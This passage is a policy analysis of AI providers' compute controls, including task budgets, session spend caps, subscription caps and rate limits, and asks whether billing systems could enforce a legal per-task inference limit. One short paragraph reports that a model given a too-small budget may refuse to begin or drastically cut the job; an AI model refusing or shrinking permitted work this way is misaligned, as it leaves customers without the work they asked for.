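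The countdown includes thinking, tool calls, tool results and the answer. It counts each piece of text once, however often the customer's software resends it. In Anthropic's example, a customer gives an agent 100,000 tokens to check a codebase for security problems.

| Request | Input tokens sent | Tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model thinks and calls a tool | About 20 | 5,000 | About 95,000 |
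| 2. It reads a 2,800-token result and calls another tool | About 7,800 | 6,800 | About 88,200 |
| 3. It reads a 1,200-token result and writes its report | About 13,000 | 7,200 | About 81,000 |

The job uses 19,000 tokens of the budget. The usage records for the same three requests would total about 35,800 tokens, some 20,800 of input and 15,000 of output. If caching works well, the countdown is the better figure for estimating computation. But an outsider couldn't read it, because only the model receives it and Anthropic's responses to the customer contain no field for the remaining budget.

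Long-running agents often replace their earlier history with a summary to save space, and after that the servers also have no record of how much of the budget the agent has spent. The customer's software has to send the remaining amount. If it sends nothing, the agent gets the full budget again, and if it sends too high a number, the agent gets a larger allowance than it should. This is harmless when customers are managing their own costs, but a legal scheme that worked this way would depend on customers to report their own usage.

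Anthropic describes the task budget as a soft hint and warns that the model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The enforced limit is `max_tokens`, which applies to each response. Anthropic's sample request sets the task budget to 64,000 tokens and `max_tokens` to 128,000, so a single response could use twice the budget before the system stopped it, and further requests could use more.

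If a budget is too small for the job, the model may refuse to begin, reduce the job drastically or stop early with part of the work done. This can happen even at Anthropic's minimum budget of 20,000 tokens if the job would normally take hours. Anthropic advises customers to measure their tasks' token use without a budget first and start from the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. A regulator setting one budget for many kinds of work couldn't fit it to each kind this way.

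An advisory budget can't stop a model that exceeds it, but it is still useful alongside a hard limit. It gives the model a chance to produce something before the system stops it, which would avoid many of the empty answers that hard limits cause.

### Session spend caps

The session budgets in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, are firm and wide in scope. Anthropic published a worked example in July 2026, and its *Session budgets* sets out the current rules. The cap works as follows.

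1. The customer sets a maximum in US cents when creating the session. A session that starts without a cap can never gain one.
2. As the agent works, Anthropic's platform adds up the cost of everything the session uses. It counts tokens at each model's public list price, along with the standard charges for web searches and running time.
3. Before each new model request, the platform compares the total with the cap. If the total has reached the cap, the platform doesn't send the request.
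4. Requests already in progress run to completion, so the final cost can slightly exceed the cap.
5. The session then goes idle and keeps its history and files. It accepts the results of tools that were already running but rejects any message that would start new work.
6. If the customer raises or removes the cap, the agent resumes from where it stopped.

In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a cap of 10 cents to research a software market and write a brief. The agent paused after about 14 seconds and 11 tool calls, having spent 12 cents and written nothing. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, it resumed without further instruction and finished at $1.83, about 18 times the original cap.

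The 20% overshoot in this example is large only because the cap was so small. The excess can't be more than one request for each thread, meaning each agent or subagent at work in the session, so it becomes a smaller share of the cap as the cap grows. The maximum excess rises with the number of threads. In an extreme case, twenty threads running Sonnet 5.5 could each begin a maximum-length response just before the session reached its cap, and together generate another 2.56 million output tokens. A regulator could allow for this by setting the cap lower or restricting the number of threads.

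All the threads in a session share one budget, so a customer can't avoid the cap by handing work to subagents within the session. A hard token limit on each request lacks this protection, because a customer can split the work across separate requests. The platform charges each thread at the price of the model it uses, including any second model that the agent consults for advice.

Dollars are an imperfect substitute for computation. At the pause in Avilla's example, the session reported 471 input tokens and 606 output tokens, a count that probably excludes cached text. Ten of the 11 tool calls were web searches, which cost 10 cents in total at the standard price. Avilla describes the cap as counting only token costs, but the numbers fit the fuller list of costs in the current rules, and searches probably used up most of the budget. Under the same cap, an agent that did no searching could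 have used several times as many tokens.

Even for tokens alone, the amount of computation per dollar varies. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a dollar buys 25,000 output tokens or 125,000 tokens of new input, which is about five times as much computation. The same cap also buys 25% more tokens with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, because Fable 5.2 is cheaper. Anthropic applies list prices to everyone, so a customer with a negotiated discount reaches the cap after the same amount of work as a customer without one. It rejects any attempt to create a budgeted session with a model that has no public list price.

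The cap restrains the agent but not the customer. Anyone who controls the session through the customer's account can raise the cap at any time, to any figure above what the session has already spent, or remove it permanently. This doesn't require a person. Avilla describes an arrangement in which Anthropic's platform notifies a supervising program that a session has reached its cap, and the program decides whether to raise it. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a similar cap, measured in the company's AI credits, but there the user must decide whether an exhausted session continues.

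The cap also applies to each session separately. A customer can set up a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, for example every night, but the deployment's total spending has no cap. Thirty nightly sessions, each capped at $20, could spend $600 in total, whether they were separate jobs or parts of one job. Anthropic has separate spending limits for whole organisations, but those aren't tied to individual tasks either.

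Customers who run agents in their own software can get a similar control from the Agent SDK. Its `max_budget_usd` setting stops an agent when spending reaches a threshold, and in recent versions it also blocks new subagents and stops those still running in the background, according to Anthropic. The SDK calculates spending on the customer's side and sets no limit by default. A limit protects customers from an agent that runs up a bill overnight, but customers who wanted to exceed it could change the number or use different software.

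| Control | Unit | Scope | Firmness | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Named level | One request, or an agent's whole session | None; the model uses what the task seems to need | Customer; the provider defines the levels and the default |
| Hard token limit | Output tokens, including reasoning | One response | The provider's system cuts off the response | Customer, up to the provider's maximum |
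| Turn cap in the Agent SDK | Rounds of tool use | One agent loop | The customer's software stops the loop | Customer |
| Advisory budget | Tokens generated, plus tool results | One agent loop | The model tries to finish in time but can exceed it | Customer |
| Spending limit in the Agent SDK | US dollars | One agent run, including subagents | The customer's software stops the agent | Customer |
| Session spend cap | US dollars at list prices | One hosted session, including all its threads | The provider's system pauses work before the next request | Customer, who can later raise or remove it |

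## High-compute modes, subscription caps and rate limits

Providers ration computation as well as metering it. They reserve their most computation-heavy products for expensive plans, cap how much each subscriber can use in a week or month, and limit how fast a business customer's software can use tokens. These limits apply to an account over a period, so a customer can reach one by running many small tasks, or stay within it while using an enormous amount of computation on a single task.

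### High-compute modes

A high-compute mode uses more computation on the same question, often by running several copies of a model at once. OpenAI launched a $200 monthly plan in December 2024 with unlimited access to the Pro version of its o1 model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds $200 premium subscription for heavy Claude users*. The current version, GPT-6 Pro, has a weekly message limit even on OpenAI's $500 plan.

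GPT-6 Pro runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and appears in ChatGPT's chat tab. Since 16 October 2026 it has been able to run multiple agents in parallel on different parts of a task, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Individuals need one of three Pro plans, which cost $100, $200 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. For companies, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists quotas of 15 messages a month on a Business Standard seat and 50 a week on a Business Premium seat. Each quota is shared with an older Pro model. Developers can use a pro mode through the API and pay by the token.

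Google's equivalent is Deep Think, a mode introduced in 2025 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It comes with eligible Google AI Ultra plans. 9to5Google reported that Google cut the price of the top Ultra plan from $250 to $200 a month in May 2026 without changing what the plan offers. Google's limits page previously listed a maximum of 10 Deep Think prompts a day. Deep Think prompts now count against the subscriber's general allowance and use it up faster than ordinary prompts do.

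xAI's Grok 4 Heavy has several agents attempt the same task and then compares their answers, according to hi-tech.ua's *Elon Musk’s SuperGrok Heavy AI plan costs $300 per month*. LLM Stats' *Grok-4 Heavy* adds that the agents share what they discover, that the system combines their work instead of simply taking a vote, and that it uses about ten times as much inference compute as the ordinary Grok 4. That multiple comes from a third party, and OpenAI's and Google's plan pages give no comparable figure for their own modes. xAI now keeps its SuperGrok plans, which cost from $10 to $300 a month, only for existing subscribers. AI Toolbox's *Grok Pricing 2026* (2026) describes their replacement, The X Subscription, which xAI announced on 12 October. Each of its plans has one weekly pool of usage, and the largest pool is 50 times the size of the smallest.

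A message quota limits how often a customer can use a high-compute mode but not how much computation each use takes. A Business Standard user could use the month's 15 messages for 15 one-line questions or for 15 research problems that each occupy several agents.

Some expensive options increase speed rather than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's Ultrafast setting gives a Pro 500 subscriber faster responses from the same model, but uses the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, or purchased credits at six times.

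### Subscription caps

Providers used to count messages, but most plan caps now work as weighted allowances, in which a demanding request uses more than a simple one. Google previously allowed AI Pro subscribers up to 100 prompts a day with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Ultra subscribers up to 500. On 17 May 2026 it replaced these caps with what it calls compute-based limits, which take account of the prompt's complexity, the features used and the length of the chat. AI Pro subscribers get four times the free allowance, and Ultra subscribers get 5 or 20 times the Pro allowance, depending on the plan, so the top plan offers 80 times the free allowance.

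This brings plan caps closer to measuring computation. But Google's announcement lists the factors without their weights, so a subscriber who has used 40% of the week's allowance can't convert that percentage into tokens or operations.

ChatGPT has a similar allowance for Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the Plus plan's five-hour allowance covers 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. One Astra user may therefore get nine times as many messages as another, depending on the length of the text, the reasoning level, tool use and caching.

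| Allowance | What counts | Period | Ways to continue at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | Weighted usage | A week; also five hours on some plans, but not Pro | Wait, use a saved reset, or buy credits or an instant reset |
| GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT | Messages | A week or a month | Wait or switch to another model |
| Claude | Weighted usage | Five hours and a week | Wait, use a saved reset or buy usage credits |
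| Gemini | Weighted usage | Five hours and a week | Wait; credits are available for the Flow and Antigravity tools |

Anthropic's individual plans start with Pro at $20 a month. Max costs $100 and gives five times as much usage as Pro, with a separate weekly limit for the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Anthropic renamed its $200 plan from Max 20x to Ultra at the end of October 2026. Ultra's weekly allowance is only ten times Pro's, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026). Anthropic removes the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers once it has verified their accounts, which it does automatically from information such as payment history.

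Customers can get past most of these caps by paying more. OpenAI sells some Plus and Pro subscribers an instant reset of both their five-hour and weekly allowances. Anthropic sells Pro subscribers usage credits to keep working past their limits. xAI added sections on extra credits and an "Auto Top Up" to its documentation in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

Providers also waive their caps as a courtesy. When GPT-6 Astra's launch was delayed in September 2026, OpenAI gave eligible subscribers a saved reset on each of two consecutive days and refreshed everyone's limits three days later.

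On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced that it would add a weekly limit to its existing five-hour one from 28 August. The limit was aimed at heavy users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*. In the notice, reposted in *Claude weekly rate limits*, the company promised "a fairer experience for all users". Most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model. A week has only 168 hours, so Anthropic was assuming that these customers would run several copies at once. It also began selling Max subscribers extra usage at API prices, so heavy users could pay to continue past the limit.

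The limits have since gone up. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* raised Claude Code's weekly allowance by 50% from 13 May to 31 August 2026. Saini (2026) reports in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent 25% increase followed on 14 September. On 29 September, OpenAI told subscribers that it would reduce the allowance on its $200 plan, but a month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. A safety limit that changed this often would be hard to defend as a judgement about risk.

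### API rate limits and spend limits

API customers pay for each token, so they have no weekly allowance to exhaust. Providers instead limit how many requests an account can make or tokens it can use per minute or day, and how much it can spend per month. Both limits depend on the account's usage tier.

| Company | Paid tiers | How an account moves up | Monthly spend cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start, Build, Scale | Usage history and account standing, or on request | $500, $1,000, $200,000 |
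| OpenAI | Build, Launch, Grow | Total credit purchases | A limit that OpenAI approves for each organisation |
| Google | Tiers 1, 2, 3 | Total payments and time since the first payment | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Besides these standard tiers, Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an Evaluation tier with lower limits for new accounts and a Custom tier with no monthly cap.

The companies count tokens towards their rate limits differently. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output, leaves out text that the model reads from the cache, and counts output as the model generates it. OpenAI counts either the maximum output the customer has set or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger, so a customer who sets a high maximum can reach the limit without using many tokens. Google's per-minute token limit usually covers only input, so a model could reason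 at great length without affecting it. Google also limits spending over any ten minutes to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on Tier 3, and reasoning counts towards that limit because customers pay for it.

A rate limit slows a large task but doesn't end it. A customer's software that exceeds the limit gets an error message and can try again shortly afterwards, which OpenAI's official software packages do automatically. Anthropic replenishes an account's capacity continuously, so the software doesn't have to wait for the next full minute.

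The monthly spend cap is much firmer. When an organisation reaches it, Anthropic rejects all of the organisation's API requests, including retries, until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner.

Customers can sometimes raise even a firm cap with a small payment. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer describes a game or story service called Starfilled Stories that stopped producing images in April 2026. The account was on Tier 1 and had spent $226.97 of its $250 monthly cap. The developer paid $41.30 to qualify for Tier 2, whose cap is eight times as high. Google's billing page registered the upgrade, but its rate-limiting system kept applying the old tier. The developer complained that the cap had not risen quickly enough after the payment. Google intends such payments to raise the cap, and its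 *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents automatic increases as a benefit to customers.

### Spending a whole month's allowance on one task

It might seem that these limits already restrict the computation available for a task, since no task can use more than the account that runs it. The numbers are too large for that to help. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 800,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2. Over a day, that comes to

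800,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,152,000,000 output tokens.

An account could use all 1.15 billion output tokens a day on a single problem. At the list price of $40 per million, they would cost about $46,000 a day, excluding input. The account would reach the $200,000 monthly cap in a little over four days, after generating five billion output tokens. Generating them would take roughly 10^21 operations if the model had 100 billion active parameters, the illustrative figure used earlier.

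One agent couldn't generate text fast enough to do this, but about 133 agents working at once could, assuming each generates 100 tokens a second. That is well within the number that Fable 5.2 can coordinate. The account would have to build up to the full rate, because Anthropic also limits how sharply usage can rise from one minute to the next. It could get more computation by also using Claude Opus 5.5, which has its own limit of two million output tokens a minute.

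Parallel attempts are even easier to arrange. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and every request could contain the same question, which would be the 100,000-fold increase that worried Ord. If each attempt produced 3,300 output tokens, as in the earlier invoice example, the batch would cost about $13,200 at the standard output price, well within the Scale tier's monthly cap.

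New customers have lower limits but can still use a lot of compute on one task. The Start tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5.2 and $500 of spending a month. The $500 would buy 12.5 million output tokens, which a customer could use on one task in just over two hours.

### Reaching a cap through small tasks

A message cap can also block a user whose questions need little computation. A Business Premium user who asks GPT-6 Pro ten short questions every working day will use up the week's 50 messages by Friday evening and can't ask another until the allowance resets. A colleague who sends one extremely demanding message that week will still have 49 left.

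Weighted allowances are fairer to light requests, but they still add up usage across separate tasks. In *Pro Plan usage limits*, another thread on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber reports having to wait seven days after about two days of normal use. The subscriber knew about the five-hour limit but didn't expect a week's wait. The thread gives no token counts, so the work may have been heavier than it felt, but a weekly cap counts total usage regardless of whether it came from one task or a hundred.

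Lowering the weekly cap wouldn't turn it into a per-task limit. Suppose a regulator wanted to allow at most 10 million tokens per task, and a customer had 100 legitimate tasks of a million tokens each to do every week. That customer would need a weekly cap of at least 100 million tokens, but someone else with the same cap could put all of it into one task and use ten times the regulator's limit. If the regulator reduced the weekly cap to 10 million, the first customer could do only ten of the 100 tasks each week. Anyone willing to spread a task over several weeks could still exceed 10 million tokens, because the allowance resets each week.

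A customer can get closer to a per-task limit by dividing up its own account. Anthropic lets an organisation create workspaces, each with its own spend and rate limits, so a company could open one for every large project. This helps control costs, but the company decides what goes into each workspace and can raise the limit up to its organisation's cap. The default workspace's spend limit also might not count or stop some usage, including sessions in Claude Managed Agents.

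### Limits that rise with payment

Providers describe these systems mainly as ways to share capacity and prevent unexpected bills. OpenAI says rate limits keep one organisation from slowing the service for everyone else and protect against abuse. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it, which threatens the service rather than people outside it. Anthropic also mentions misuse and fraud, and starts new customers on low limits while they build up a history. Low starting limits give some protection against a stranger with a stolen credit card, but little against an established customer with a dangerous project.

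The limits usually rise as customers spend more. A Google customer can reach Tier 3 by paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days from the first payment. At OpenAI, a new organisation can use a million tokens a minute on the flagship models, and 40 million after buying $500 in credits, according to Respan's *OpenAI API rate limits*. OpenAI offers large organisations "virtually unlimited messages" on eligible base models, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, and organisations with token-based contracts pay for what they use.

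Anthropic is a partial exception, since its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* states that no deposit or purchase moves an account up a tier. But customers still have to spend money on the API to build the usage history needed to move up, and they can request higher limits once they are using half of their current ones.

Giving higher limits to customers with a record of paying makes commercial sense, since they are less likely to leave a bill unpaid and their revenue helps pay for more capacity. But it is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the people most able to spend heavily on a few dangerous questions get the highest limits. A legal ceiling would have to apply equally to new customers and to those paying millions of dollars a month, and sales staff could not be allowed to waive it.

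The same software could still enforce such a rule. Anthropic's system already blocks further work when an account reaches its monthly cap, whatever the customer's software does. A provider could replace the commercial cap with a legal one and remove the options to upgrade, buy credits or ask for an exception. It could also restrict only its most capable models, as Anthropic does with the separate weekly limit for Fable.

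Changing the size of a cap would be easier than changing what usage it counts. An account's monthly total includes everything the customer does, but a legal per-task limit would need a total for each task. OpenAI's Codex desktop app has something close to this. It can show a recent chat's usage over its whole lifetime, including work by subagents. However, the display doesn't limit usage, and a user can continue the same task in a new chat, which gets its own total.

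## Could the billing system enforce a legal per-task limit?

A regulator who wanted to enforce a per-task limit through providers' billing systems would be relying on five premises:

1. The provider sees the computation that a task uses.
2. It can tell which requests belong to the same task.
3. It can stop the work at the limit.
4. People outside the company can check its records.
5. Enough of the use that matters to the regulator passes through providers of this kind.

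The plan fails if any one of these premises is false. Providers' own documentation is enough to judge whether they can see the computation, group the requests and stop the work. The other two premises need separate evidence, because the documentation can't show whether the counts in a usage record are true or how much work customers do with other companies or on their own machines.

### Seeing the computation

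A provider must count tokens as its models generate them, because its system cuts off a response at the hard token limit. Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services and found that all four give customers a token count for each request, with separate figures for reasoning and cached text. Ansari concludes that a regulator that required such records could expect companies to comply quickly.

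The provider doesn't see computation that an agent starts elsewhere, such as on the customer's own computer. Its billing system could therefore enforce a legal limit on the tokens that its models generate for a task, but not on all the computing the task uses.

Output tokens, including reasoning tokens, are the only quantity that providers already count well enough for a legal limit. A limit measured in operations would depend on confidential figures for each model, and one measured in energy would be harder still, since Ansari found no vendor that reports the energy used by a single request.

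### Telling which requests form one task

A hosted agent service automatically groups work into sessions. But ordinary API customers send separate requests, and only they know which ones belong to the same task.

A law could make customers label every request with a task number. Honest companies could comply at little cost, but anyone who wanted to exceed the limit could start a new number partway through a task. The provider couldn't tell from the label that the work was the same.

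The provider could instead try to link requests itself. Caching systems already detect when a request begins with the text of an earlier one, as an agent's requests normally do. Cryptographic signatures offer a firmer link. According to Ansari, Anthropic signs its models' hidden reasoning cryptographically so that it can recognise the reasoning when a customer sends it back. Google does something similar, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. A provider could in principle put a running token total inside these signed blocks, so that the total follows the conversation from one request to the next.

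That would work reasonably well for a single agent that keeps its history. It would fail if the customer summarised the history in new words, gave subagents new instructions or sent a thousand reworded versions of one question. Looser matching would catch more of these cases but would also count some unrelated jobs as one task. Two hundred programmers at one company might use the same instructions and code for unrelated jobs, and a system that added their tokens together could stop all of them, even if each was far below the limit. The system would also have to examine what customers write, which raises privacy problems.

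Better software wouldn't fully solve this, because a task has no natural boundary. A manager might count rewriting a payroll program as one task, while the programmers count it as forty. The law would have to choose a unit, and the hosted session is the best one available. But a customer whose session had stopped at the limit could copy its files into a new session and continue. A provider that hosts the files could count the compute already used toward the new session's limit, but not if the customer downloaded the files and uploaded them again under other names.

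Providers can therefore group requests within a hosted session, and to some extent within one agent's conversation, but not reliably when a customer deliberately divides the work.

### Stopping work at the limit

Stopping a task at its limit is easier than identifying which requests belong to it. Providers already cut off responses, pause sessions and block accounts for the rest of the month. Ansari points out that a regulator could control how much inference an account can do by changing its quota, with no new infrastructure. Ansari also notes that providers have documented procedures for suspending customers or ending their access.

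The main change would be to take control of the cap away from the customer. Anthropic's platform already rejects some caps. It returned an error when Avilla tried to set one below what the session had already used. A similar check could reject any cap above the legal maximum.

The provider would also have to deal with overshoot, since the present system lets requests already in progress finish. It could prevent this by reserving tokens in advance:

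tokens used + tokens reserved for requests in progress ≤ legal limit.

Before starting a request, the platform would reserve the request's maximum output, then release whatever the model didn't use. OpenAI's rate limits already count a request's maximum output in much the same way. If a session had a limit of two million tokens and had used 1.95 million, ten subagents working at once could reserve only 5,000 tokens each. The session would never exceed its limit, but some of the last responses would probably be cut off.

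### Twenty mechanisms and the meaning of "deployable"

Ansari's taxonomy shows how many of the parts for such a system already exist. It sorts twenty mechanisms for governing inference into three groups. Monitoring mechanisms record what a system does, verification mechanisms provide evidence that the records are true, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what the system can do.

| Group | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires research | Speculative |
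|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token accounting; reasoning and cache accounting; region of service; account identity and request tracing | Logging which parts of a model each request activates | | Energy and cost per request |
| Verification | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; records of retrieved sources; access to reasoning traces | Secure hardware that attests which model ran | Mathematical proofs of a computation; a certificate for each output | |
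| Enforcement | Licensing and access control; output filters; geographic restrictions; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated workspaces for tools; off-switches | | | |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are currently deployable, meaning that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology in production. They include token accounting, reasoning-token accounting and rate limiting, which all four vendors offer. Near-term mechanisms need two to three years of integration or scaling up. Mechanisms that require research lack key components and are five to ten years away, and speculative ones exist only as academic ideas.

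The rating covers whether a mechanism can be deployed, not whether it would withstand evasion. Rate limiting counts as deployable because providers use it every day, and it would get the same rating even if customers could avoid it by opening a second account. Evaluation reports also count as deployable, although their accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. Ansari assesses resistance to evasion separately and finds it much weaker, especially against a capable organisation that runs models on its own hardware.

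None of the twenty mechanisms caps a single task. The closest is rate limiting, which applies to an organisation, a user or an access key. Session budgets would have been a better match, but Avilla demonstrated them two months after Ansari's evidence, which dates from 22 May 2026. The figure of fifteen out of twenty is therefore encouraging for meters and switches, but it is not evidence that a provider can group requests into tasks.

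Ansari also rates how useful each mechanism would be to different authorities. For a national regulator, ordinary token accounting and rate limits are primary tools, while reasoning-token accounting is a supporting one. Ansari warns that a regime that relied mainly on reasoning-token accounting would be misusing it. Token counts are better suited to identifying tasks for closer attention.

All the ratings are one author's judgements. A second rater independently scored a random sample of seven mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two (signed tool calls and reasoning traces). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when they counted equally. The sample is so small that changing one rating would move the 0.74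 figure by about 0.13. Nobody else checked the evasion and regulatory usefulness ratings. Ansari also confirmed vendors' features by searching their documentation for keywords instead of reading it in full, and Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages long. The finding that providers count tokens and limit rates is safe, because the companies' own pages describe both in detail, but the finer distinctions are less certain.

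### One session under three kinds of limit

Suppose a law limited each session to two million output tokens, including reasoning. A software company asks a hosted agent to move a large program into a new programming language. The lead agent and nine subagents would need 500 requests averaging 5,000 output tokens each, or 2.5 million in total. The job would reach the limit after about 400 requests, when the output would have cost $80 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price.

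| | Ceiling | Trigger | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider logs | Running total for all ten agents, tokens reserved, time of the stop | Running total, time the session passed the limit, the review and its result | Budget stated at the start, total at the end |
| When it acts | Before any request that could take the total past two million | As soon as the total reaches two million | Before the session starts and after it ends |
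| What it has to build | A token cap that customers can't raise, reservations, a way to carry totals into new sessions | Live alerts, a review team, rules for approving or refusing work | A standard report, secure storage, a channel to the regulator |

The provider couldn't just use its existing session cap, because that cap is set in dollars and also covers input tokens and web searches. If those made up a third of the bill, an $80 cap would stop the agent after about 1.33 million output tokens.

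Under a ceiling, the session stops with about four-fifths of the work done. The files survive, but a program split between two languages may be useless. The company has a strong reason to open a second session and finish the work there, using another 500,000 tokens, so the ceiling works only if the provider recognises the second session as a continuation of the first.

A trigger for human review could use more of the platform's existing features. Anthropic's platform can already pause a session, notify a supervising program and later resume from the same point. The provider would send that notification to its own reviewers and hold the session until they approved it. If this happened at midnight, the agent might sit idle until morning. The law could let work continue during the review to avoid this delay, but a dangerous task might then finish before anyone looked at it.

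With a declaration, the company might, for example, state a budget of two million tokens, and the provider would later report that the session used 2.5 million. Exceeding the budget doesn't stop the agent. The provider has the least to build, and customers have little reason to disguise their work by splitting it up, but the regulator gets information without direct control over the task.

### Declared reasoning budgets

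*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 poster by Caparelli Piochi for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can configure for a single call to a model. Signed API specifications and logs good enough to audit would support the declaration. Developers would then run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum.

The proposal addresses what *The Inference Gap* calls the "evaluation staleness gap". A developer might test a model with a small token budget, find it safe, and then sell it with a much larger one. Declaring the maximum budget would give testers a definite figure to use. The proposal also avoids having to define a task, because a provider handles each call as a unit.

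For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure would presumably be its maximum response length of 128,000 tokens. Gemini 4 Carbon would need more than one figure, because its maximum is lower through the reseller ngrok than through Google Cloud. A signature on the specification would prove who issued it and that nobody had altered it since, but the proposal also needs auditable logs to check that the provider's servers applied it.

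Agents are harder to cover. The session in the worked example averaged 5,000 output tokens per request, so it could have used 2.5 million tokens under a declared per-request maximum of 128,000. Caparelli Piochi recognises that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls and that testing single calls misses what emerges when calls are combined. A declaration that covered agents would have to state the largest session a customer could run, but there may currently be no maximum because customers can create sessions without a cap.

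The poster also states that the combined inference compute of agents can far exceed the model's training compute. That may be true of all the use a popular model gets, but it isn't true of a single ordinary task. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, a task that made 300 calls and generated 128,000 tokens in each would produce 38.4 million tokens and take about 8 × 10^18 operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, the poster's example of a capable model below the EU threshold, took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than 400,000 times as many.

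Caparelli Piochi limits the budget declaration to models that customers reach through a provider's API. Developers of open-weight models would publish the information in the model's documentation, where it could guide testing but not restrict use. A third reform would require providers to keep full reasoning traces for high-risk applications and show them to auditors on request. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding all three reforms to the EU's code of practice as technical annexes. Developers could adopt the budget declaration and the tests without any research breakthrough. The value of the traces is less certain, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

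### Long legitimate work

The first people to reach a two-million-token limit would mostly be mathematicians, programmers and others with long, difficult and harmless tasks. Ord expects extra inference to help with work that needs methodical reasoning or takes people a long time. The limit would fall within normal commercial use, since Anthropic gives advice on agent tasks with budgets in the millions of tokens.

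A uniform limit would also affect models unequally. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one, so a tight limit would reduce the larger model's performance more on that kind of work. The paper also found that, on a set of difficult science questions, a model with a tenth of another's training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to match its score. A limit of two million tokens for the stronger model would therefore be equivalent to about 29 million for the weaker one on those questions.

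Supporters of a limit could answer the objection by proposing licences. Universities, software companies and other approved customers would receive a higher limit or no limit. Ansari found that all four vendors already control which customers can use which models, so the software already exists. Deciding who qualifies would be harder. A licence scheme would probably favour large institutions over independent researchers, and a criminal could steal a licensed account or work for a licensed company.

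Reviewing sessions that exceed the limit would be less severe than refusing them. Ansari compares inference governance to anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks report suspicious transactions and those above certain amounts, and authorities adjust the thresholds over time. A long session, like a large transaction, could attract attention without being illegal. But if a provider ran a million sessions a day and one in a thousand exceeded the limit, half-hour reviews would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 full-time staff. Reviewers would also have to judge what each task was for, and a skilled customer could give a dangerous task an innocent description.

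The best reply is to limit only models that are safe with little computation and dangerous with a lot, since a per-task limit reduces risk only for those. Tests with different amounts of computation could identify these models, and the regulator could set each one's limit below the amount at which it became dangerous. Mathematicians and programmers could still do their longest jobs on other models.

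This makes the limit depend on the quality of the tests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes developers shifting from asking what a model can do at most to asking what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. An enforced token limit would make the second question easier to answer, because testers would know the largest budget a customer could use in one session. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee everything customers will build around a model. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A limit set only slightly below the dangerous level would therefore leave too little room for better techniques.

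The regulator would also have to keep revising the limit. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens and, on most of the tests, can use more tokens before their scores stop rising.

### Powers under current law

Current law gives regulators much more power to obtain information about a model than to limit what customers do with it. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's powers to demand information (*Article 91*), test models (*Article 92*) and order recalls (*Article 93*) took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

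Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the AI Act. That could include usage records. But the Act doesn't limit the compute used for a task, so the Commission couldn't demand those records merely to find out who had run a long session. It would need to connect its request to another duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

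Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or when the information it has received is insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that investigators may demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the provider's own employees. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Investigators could use this access to test a model with large token budgets, or to examine the system that counts tokens. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

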